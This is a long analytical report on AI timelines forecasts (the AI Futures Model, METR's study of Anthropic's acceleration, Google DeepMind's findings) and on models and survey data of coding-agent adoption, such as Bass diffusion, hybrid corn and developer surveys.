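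The forecasters also allowed for factors that the two methods left out. With these included, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters together gave 2033. All of these medians were later than 2027, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in the models.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress speeds itself up. At each step, agents can do a share of coding tasks that rises along an S-curve as models improve. Agents and human engineers do the coding for experiments. How much the company learns from these experiments depends on that coding work, the computing power available, and research taste (the ability to pick the experiments worth running). The company uses what it learns to train a better model with the same computing power.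 That model can do a larger share of the coding, and the cycle repeats.

The simulation combines better methods and more computing power into one quantity, effective compute. If new methods let a company get the same result from half as much computing power, its effective compute has doubled without buying any chips. In August 2026 the group updated the simulation to include the time needed to train a new model before any improvement takes effect, which made very sudden accelerations less likely.

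This kind of simulation can represent changes that a trend line can't, such as research speeding up while the supply of chips grows more slowly. But it still needs a set level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives. At first, the group used METR's time horizons to set that level.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the first revision, came out in April 2026 and moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The three forecasters gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's revised task suite, added three new models including Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

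The first three changes came from new measurements. Kokotajlo made the last one by judgment, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months, so moving the finishing point closer accounts for roughly a third of Kokotajlo's revision.

### Extrapolating uplift

By August the group had grown dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

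They extend the trend in uplift minus one. Engineers who get no benefit from AI have an uplift of 1, so subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds. If this part doubles every *d* months, the wait for the Automated Coder is:

months = *d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

*U*₀ is the uplift today and *U*₁ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which affect the date most.

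| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The finishing point matters much less here than it did for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full simulation, delays the forecast date by less than four months. But the starting point is now a problem, because nobody knows today's uplift with any precision. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a compromise between a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. METR thought its own result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

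The doubling time also came partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, had put Anthropic ahead of its trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

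If staff always overstate the added part by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. If their exaggeration has grown along with their enthusiasm, the estimated doubling time is too short. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers of this kind in its own research. The surveys are therefore some evidence that uplift has grown fast, but weak evidence of the exact rate.

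### Extrapolating revenue

The third method, also new in August, uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues found that annualised revenue, the latest month's revenue times twelve, had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend this relationship and guess what a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but its recent growth rate can't last long. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year, and was in the range of $10 billion by early 2026. Four more years at that rate would take it to $100 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. At sixfold growth a year, it would reach $100 trillion only about 14 months later. Growth must slow well before then, as customers run out of money to spend on AI, and the group already assumed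 five- to sevenfold growth for this reason. The method is useful only if the Automated Coder arrives while revenue is still far below world output.

Revenue also combines the effects of capability and adoption. If firms buy more of last year's models because they have learned how to use them, revenue rises even though no model has improved. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on other factors, such as profit margins and the share of computing power that a company reserves for customers. These factors add error to predictions of when coding will be automated.

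All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. However, Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the support their agreement provides. He chose them without first calculating the results, but the group concedes that existing views may have influenced its choices.

The authors' overall forecasts in August still differed widely, even though they shared a model.

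| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, with no deliberate slowdown. Lifland's dates are later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had made a similar adjustment before, when the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone. Lifland chose 2030 instead, and by August 2026 thought it had been the better answer.

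### Grading AI 2027

The group also checks its dates by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026 it estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and by July it had raised this estimate to about 75%. AI 2027 put full coding automation at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. Full automation would instead take 28 months at 75% of the predicted pace, arriving in August 2027, or 32 months at 65%, arriving in December 2027.

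The single percentage is an average of predictions that differed widely in accuracy. AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was well below the prediction. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The average was 58% to 66% when calculated by category and 75% when calculated over individual predictions.

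Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI was adding only 17% of the predicted uplift to software research. A reply from the AI 2027 side pointed to revenue, which had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The objection looks stronger than the reply for the automation of coding, because uplift measures what AI adds to programmers' work, while revenue can grow for other reasons. But the shortfall arose mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so it reflects a bad starting figure as much as slow progress.

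### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, soon overshadowed these grades. The study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

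METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, comes from comparing two slopes on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026.

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes METR's preferred analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, so that part of the acceleration is only the scores catching up with the models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Only the first would be a reason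 to reduce the estimate, and the published data don't show which explanation is right.

The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, but by allowing for a one-off jump in scores with Mythos, as Rodriguez explains in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. That is a fair defence of METR, but it gives outsiders no further evidence. On the public evidence alone, an acceleration of about 1.4 is as defensible as one of 1.9.

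METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is even harder to check. METR thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 but a smaller one since. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant that could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual gains differ from the company's. With a starting value of 12, the uplift formula would put the Automated Coder about four months away.

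The evidence Anthropic redacted included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

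METR disclosed two other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. Neither bears directly on the figure of 1.9, but both matter more than they would in a study with open data, because readers have to rely more on METR's judgment.

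The estimate also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, the company had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's private figures came to 1.97, and that the company says in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed the threshold.

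### Google DeepMind and the role of computing power

In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant overall acceleration of its own research, as iXBT describes in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

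Google's and METR's numbers differ less than their conclusions do. Google's index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, but a change of that size is hard to detect in half a year. A true acceleration by a factor of 1.3 would fit Google's data and would also be at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic. If Google's progress had already sped up in late 2025, as Anthropic's did, the comparison would also understate the change, because the old trend would include some of the faster months. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

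Extra computing power may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration too. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company also needs computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it, since otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

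software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. Labour therefore accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's true share is below half.

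Tadepalli doesn't dispute that Anthropic has sped up. Rodriguez reports that he set out to cast doubt on METR's finding with public data and ended up convinced. The disagreement is about the cause, and it is partly about how to divide credit between AI and computing power, because the extra computing power might not have been worth buying without AI to use it. The cause still matters for a forecast, because if each further acceleration requires a matching increase in computing power for experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast the feedback can run, however good the agents become.

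### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They note that this is a much larger effect than making engineers 1.7 times as productive. In the formula Tadepalli uses, labour would have to rise 2.6-fold to speed up software progress that much by itself.

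All the authors now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest influence on the change.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
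| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last revision is larger than it looks from the dates alone, because it concerns a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland had not expected even the Automated Coder until 2030.

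The authors admit that their model had practically ruled out what they now believed. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. To reach even odds, someone who fully trusted that figure would need evidence at least 24 times as likely if the speedup were 1.7 or more as if it were smaller. It is hard to believe that METR's report, with its wide range and redacted evidence, was that strong. The authors reasonably concluded that their model had been wrong, but they could not establish why.

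They nevertheless used the same model for part of the new forecast. They ran it many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, three months later. That result deserves little weight, because the model's makers had thought such runs very unlikely, and in most of them AI already had good research taste by September. The dates were later when the runs also had to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May, because this implied slower growth.

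The simpler extrapolations are easier to assess. Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. None of these allows for further acceleration, which would make the dates earlier. The last also relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. All three draw heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so their similar dates don't show whether other companies are moving as fast.

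## How is the spread of a new technology forecast?

The AI Futures Project's dates apply to a leading AI company using its own best models. Most other firms buy their coding agents, and they start using them at different times. Researchers who study diffusion, the growth of adoption and intensity of use across a population, explain these differences in timing in two main ways. In contagion models, people adopt a technology because others already have. In threshold models, they adopt it once it is worth more to them than it costs. The choice between the two matters for coding agents because improvements in AI directly affect adoption in threshold models but not in the basic contagion model.

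### Contagion

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Mansfield studied how fast firms in four industries took up twelve innovations, such as the diesel locomotive. Each firm that adopts an innovation makes it look less risky to competitors and puts more pressure on them to adopt it too. Adoption therefore speeds up as the number of users grows and slows when few non-users remain, so the share of firms using the innovation follows a logistic curve.

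Besides imitation, Mansfield considered how profitable an innovation was and how much a firm had to invest at the start, and these two factors accounted for most of the difference in speed between innovations. By that reasoning, coding agents should spread quickly, since a firm can try one for the price of a monthly subscription.

The best-known contagion model comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested it on sales data for eleven household products. Its equation is:

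d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − *F* is the share who haven't yet. Each year, a fraction *p* + *qF* of those remaining adopt. The constant *p* measures adoption that happens regardless of others, and *q* measures the influence of existing users.

Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38 a year. These values are illustrative and are not estimates for coding tools. At the start nobody has adopted, so adoption grows at 3 percentage points a year. At 50% adoption it grows at (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5, or 11 points a year. At 90% few people are left, and growth falls to under 4 points. Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach any level:

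*t* = ln[(1 + *qF*/*p*) / (1 − *F*)] / (*p* + *q*)

| Values | Years to 5% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| *q* doubled to 0.76 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| *p* doubled to 0.06 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Doubling *q* brings the 90% date forward by almost five years but the 5% date by only about ten weeks. The first 5% of adoption therefore gives a forecaster very little information about *q*, although *q* largely determines when most people will adopt.

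### Why early data don't pin down the curve

The ceiling makes the problem worse, because *F* is a share of eventual adopters and nobody knows early on how many there will be. The first column of the table uses the original values and assumes that everyone eventually adopts. The second uses 0.06 for *p* and 0.41 for *q*, and assumes that only half the population ever adopts.

| Year | Adoption if the ceiling is 100% | Adoption if the ceiling is 50% |
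|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 65% | 42% |
| 10 | 81% | 47% |

For three years the two columns differ by less than one percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Early growth depends mostly on *p* times the ceiling and on *q* minus *p*, and both are the same in the two columns. The ceiling otherwise affects growth only through a term that contains the square of adoption. This term has little effect at 5% adoption, where the square is 0.25%.

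Better statistics do more to reveal this uncertainty than to reduce it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* shows how to calculate approximate margins of error for the Bass model's parameters, and how large a sample a forecast of a given accuracy requires. Those margins assume that the model is right and that people agree on what counts as adoption, but there is no such agreement for AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey that put adoption at about 18% of American firms at the end of 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69% in a survey of executives in four countries. On the illustrative curve, adoption reaches 18% after 3.4 years and 69% after 8.4.

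The usual remedy is to borrow *p* and *q* from similar products. *Diffusion of New Products*, a review of the Bass model, concludes that the model's pattern has recurred across many products and countries, which is decent evidence for the shape of the curve. But the forecaster still has to decide which products are similar, and most products with a long sales record are ones that caught on. Bass predicted the timing of peak sales well, but he did so with historical data, which is an easier test than forecasting a product two years after its launch.

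The basic model is also limited for coding agents because it predicts when people first buy an unchanging product, and coding agents keep changing as they spread.

### Thresholds

Threshold models begin with the differences between users. The economic historian Paul David used one in 1966 to explain when farmers in the American Midwest bought mechanical reapers. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more wages on a large one, so buying it made sense only above a certain acreage. David calculated that this threshold fell from about 46 acres of grain to about 35 during the 1850s, as labour became more expensive relative to the machine, so buying a reaper then made sense on many more farms. Alan Olmstead later objected that farmers often shared reapers, which made farm size less of a barrier than David had assumed. Size is even less of a barrier for software sold by the seat or by use.

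In such a model, adoption rises as more capable agents meet more firms' thresholds. Suppose firms differ in the time horizon an agent needs for it to be worth using, with a median of 40 hours. Suppose also that these requirements form a bell curve when measured in doublings, with about two-thirds of firms within three doublings of the median (between 5 and 320 hours). Then 16% of firms adopt by the time agents reach a five-hour horizon, half by 40 hours, and 84% by 320 hours. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, adoption rises from 16% to 84% in about 25 months. If it doubles every 196 days, the same rise takes about 39 months.

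This is also an S-curve, even though the firms in the example don't influence each other. An S-shaped record of adoption is therefore not evidence for contagion. However, if agents stopped improving and their price stopped falling, adoption would continue under contagion, as non-users kept copying users, but would stop under a pure threshold model.

Both processes are probably at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared workers' use of AI with measures of how suitable their tasks are for it. Suitability explained only about half of the variation in use between workers, and some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work. Errors in the suitability measures may explain some of the rest, but a model that contains only tasks and capability clearly leaves out important differences between people.

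### Building software or buying it

Malo and colleagues set out a threshold for a larger decision, whether a firm should stop buying a piece of software and build its own with coding agents. They list the costs on each side over a chosen period:

cost of buying = price + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure

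A firm builds software instead of buying it when building costs less, after accounting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. The comparison covers only the functions the firm uses, so a company that needs an image editor just for cropping and removing backgrounds doesn't have to reproduce the other features of a commercial editor.

Malo and colleagues give no estimates for these terms, so the figures here are invented. A firm pays $2,000 a month for an application, or $72,000 over three years. Integration, administration and lock-in add $18,000, bringing the total to $90,000. The table shows the cost of building a replacement. The expected cost of failure is $10,000, based on a 5% chance of losing $200,000.

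| Cost over three years | Without agents | Code 90% cheaper | Upkeep also a third cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | $60,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Verification | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Migration | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | $54,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 |
| Expected failure | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $154,000 | $100,000 | $82,000 |

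Cutting the cost of code by 90% saves $54,000, but buying is still cheaper. Even if the code were free, building would cost $94,000. The decision changes only if agents also reduce the cost of running the software after it is written. The vendor could also respond by cutting its price. At $1,500 a month, buying would cost $72,000, and the firm would keep buying. In that case, better agents would have saved the firm money without any increase in building.

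The cost of writing code has fallen. On the coding benchmark Aider, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. The other costs may not fall as fast, and some could rise. Malo and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which an initial speedup in development came with a lasting increase in code complexity, which would make maintenance harder.

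Their most striking case is Craft, an open-source project that used agents to imitate twelve well-known applications, such as Photoshop and Excel. It grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work, but the median application was only 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps. Craft is an extreme case, and one customer replacing one narrow tool would have an easier job, but it shows that the amount of code written is a poor guide to how much work remains.

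### Start, speed and ceiling

The classic study of adoption by profit concerns maize. Hybrid corn is seed from crossed inbred lines, and it yielded about 15% to 20% more than the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to its use in each American state and in smaller districts:

share of acreage = *K* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*)))

*K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the starting date. Separating them lets a forecaster ask why each one differs from place to place. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the start to the year hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn acreage. Parts of Iowa passed that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948.

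Southern farmers were late to adopt hybrid corn largely because, for years, they had no suitable seed to buy. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to areas with a lot of corn, where they could expect the most profit, and southern research stations produced little of use until late.

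Once hybrid seed was available, the speed of adoption depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so an acre that yielded 50 bushels would gain 7.5 to 10, while one that yielded 20 would gain only 3 to 4. In the fastest areas, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in about four years.

Adoption ceilings varied for the same reason. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but adoption had levelled off at roughly 30% to 60% in dry western districts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, because the seed didn't pay for itself on poor land.

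Griliches concluded that profit explained most of the pattern, and predicted that apparent exceptions would prove less profitable than they looked. Sociologists had instead stressed personality, education and social position, which Griliches thought affected which farmers adopted first but largely cancelled out across a region. He also admitted that the explanations were hard to separate, because poor land and poor farmers usually went together.

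The same split is useful for coding agents. Low use in one kind of programming might mean that agents aren't good enough for it yet, that firms are slow to take them up, or that agents will never be worth using there. Better models would quickly solve the first problem but do much less about slow firms. The ceiling is harder to forecast than it was for corn, where a constant value fitted most areas well. Griliches expected even corn's ceiling to rise as hybrids improved, and the ceiling for coding agents could move more because they improve far faster than seed.

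Individual farmers also moved gradually. Almost no farmers in Iowa planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time they tried them, so the share of farmers using hybrids was higher than the share of land planted with them. Similarly, the share of firms that use coding agents can be higher than the share of work those firms hand over to them.

### Electric motors, adoption lags and the J-curve

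Forecasters can estimate a typical delay from a reference class, a set of similar past technologies. The most often cited case is factory electrification, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. Many early users replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That often required new buildings, and owners whose existing plants still worked had little reason to hurry.

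Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) is the standard reference on how technologies spread between countries. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. These lags cover the time until a technology arrives in a country, and widespread use comes later.

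A 45-year lag is no guide to when programmers will first try a coding agent. A developer who already has a computer, an internet connection and an online code store can start using a new agent within minutes, and existing customers may receive it as an update. Generative AI in general reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It spread that fast partly because those earlier technologies were already in place.

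The historical record is more relevant to what happens after the first trial. Firms that use agents have to change how they describe tasks, test code, divide up reviews and decide who is responsible for mistakes, much as factories had to change their layout. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, this took about ten months rather than twenty years, but managers there were pressing for more output. A bank with older systems and a regulator could take much longer.

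Competitors can also replace firms that are slow to change. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace established ones. The forecaster compares this to the number of American photo-processing workers, which took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete.

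Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. A new general-purpose technology requires investment in training, new procedures and reorganisation, but national accounts record little of this as investment. Suppose 100 programmers produce 100 units of software a year, and ten of them spend a year rebuilding the company's tests so that agents can use them. Recorded output falls to 90, even though the rebuilt tests are valuable to the firm. If all 100 then produce 120 units with the new system, recorded productivity rises by a third in one year. Measured productivity first understates the technology's benefit and later overstates it, which gives the curve its J shape.

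The survey by Yotzov and colleagues fits the early part of the J-curve. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers are also consistent with AI having had little effect because few people used it much, and the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Given the J-curve, weak productivity figures don't prove that a technology has failed, but they aren't evidence that large gains are coming either.

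### What expert panels predict

Where forecasters can't fit the models, they can ask people for their judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while members of the public predicted 10%. The typical expert gave a 75% chance that the share in 2030 would be at least 9%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page for a small prediction market, lists the panel's shorter-term forecasts of 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

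These experts expected use at work to double in two years. A time horizon that doubles every 129 days grows about fiftyfold in that time. The two quantities have different units, but the experts evidently expected use to grow far more slowly than the trend in capability.

The forecasts started from an outdated figure. Respondents were told that AI had assisted about 2% of hours in late 2024, an estimate from an early version of the research. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, AI use had already reached the experts' 2025 forecast before they made it. Correcting the starting figure would raise their 2030 forecast from 18% to about 37% if they were mainly predicting ninefold growth, but would leave it unchanged if they were mainly predicting the level of use. Murphy and colleagues' results can't show which is closer to what the experts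 had in mind.

The measure also suits chatbots better than agents. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, ask workers how many days they used AI and how long they actively used it on those days. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works alone for three hours might report less than 15 minutes. As agents become more independent, the share of assisted hours could level off or fall while agents do more of the work. The forecast also covers every occupation, so it would be a bad estimate for programmers, who adopted AI early.

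The same panel's forecasts of capability have tended to be too cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In 2025 a quarter of the experts had given AI less than a 30% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Experts could underestimate the models and still be right about how slowly offices change, so the adoption forecast isn't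 necessarily too low by a similar margin.

Expectations also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see newer models and do work that suits those models, but they may also generalise too readily from their own jobs. Such differences are only partly about the pace of AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement came mostly from their views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive.

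## How widely and how heavily are coding agents used?

Measurements of AI use from 2026 range from a quarter of American firms to nine-tenths of professional developers. These figures are compatible because the first counts firms that use any AI and the second counts developers who use coding agents. Neither measures how heavily the tools are used or how much is spent on them. A firm can double its use of agents without adding users and, if the price halves, without spending more.

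### How many developers use agents

The highest figure comes from JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, conducted from May to July, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports much lower numbers from an April poll, in which 59% of respondents used agents at work and 37% used them daily, or 40% among developers alone.

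Some developers probably started using agents between April and the summer, but the gap looks too large for that alone to explain it. The samples also differ. Stack Overflow's respondents include students and academics, who use agents less at work, and executives, who use them more. JetBrains sets quotas by region and weights its results to correct for bias toward people who already know its products, but it can't correct for everything that makes someone willing to answer a survey about programming tools.

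Surveys show the growth in coding agent use more clearly than its current level. Stack Overflow put daily use of agents at only 14% in 2025. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Anthropic's Claude Code rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by the summer, while the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Part of this growth came from developers switching tools, since the share using Cursor, a rival tool, fell from 18% to 12% over the same months.

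Figures for "AI tools" are older and higher than figures for agents, and people often confuse the two. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) found that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, including 5% who only planned to. About 51% of professional developers in the survey used AI tools daily, several times the share who used agents daily. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that the question changed in 2026 to cover agents as well as tools, so the yearly results are not strictly comparable.

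### Commits that credit an AI

Malo and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for commits that name an AI tool as an author or co-author, a measure that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. They counted 16.46 million such commits in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier.

The search misses private code and any public commits where neither the tool nor the developer added a credit line. Even in Craft, the project that used agents to imitate well-known applications, the researchers could confirm AI credits on only 61% of 11,760 commits, though people may have written some of the others. The search can also count the same work twice, because one commit can carry two tools' signatures and people copy projects, including their commit history, into new repositories.

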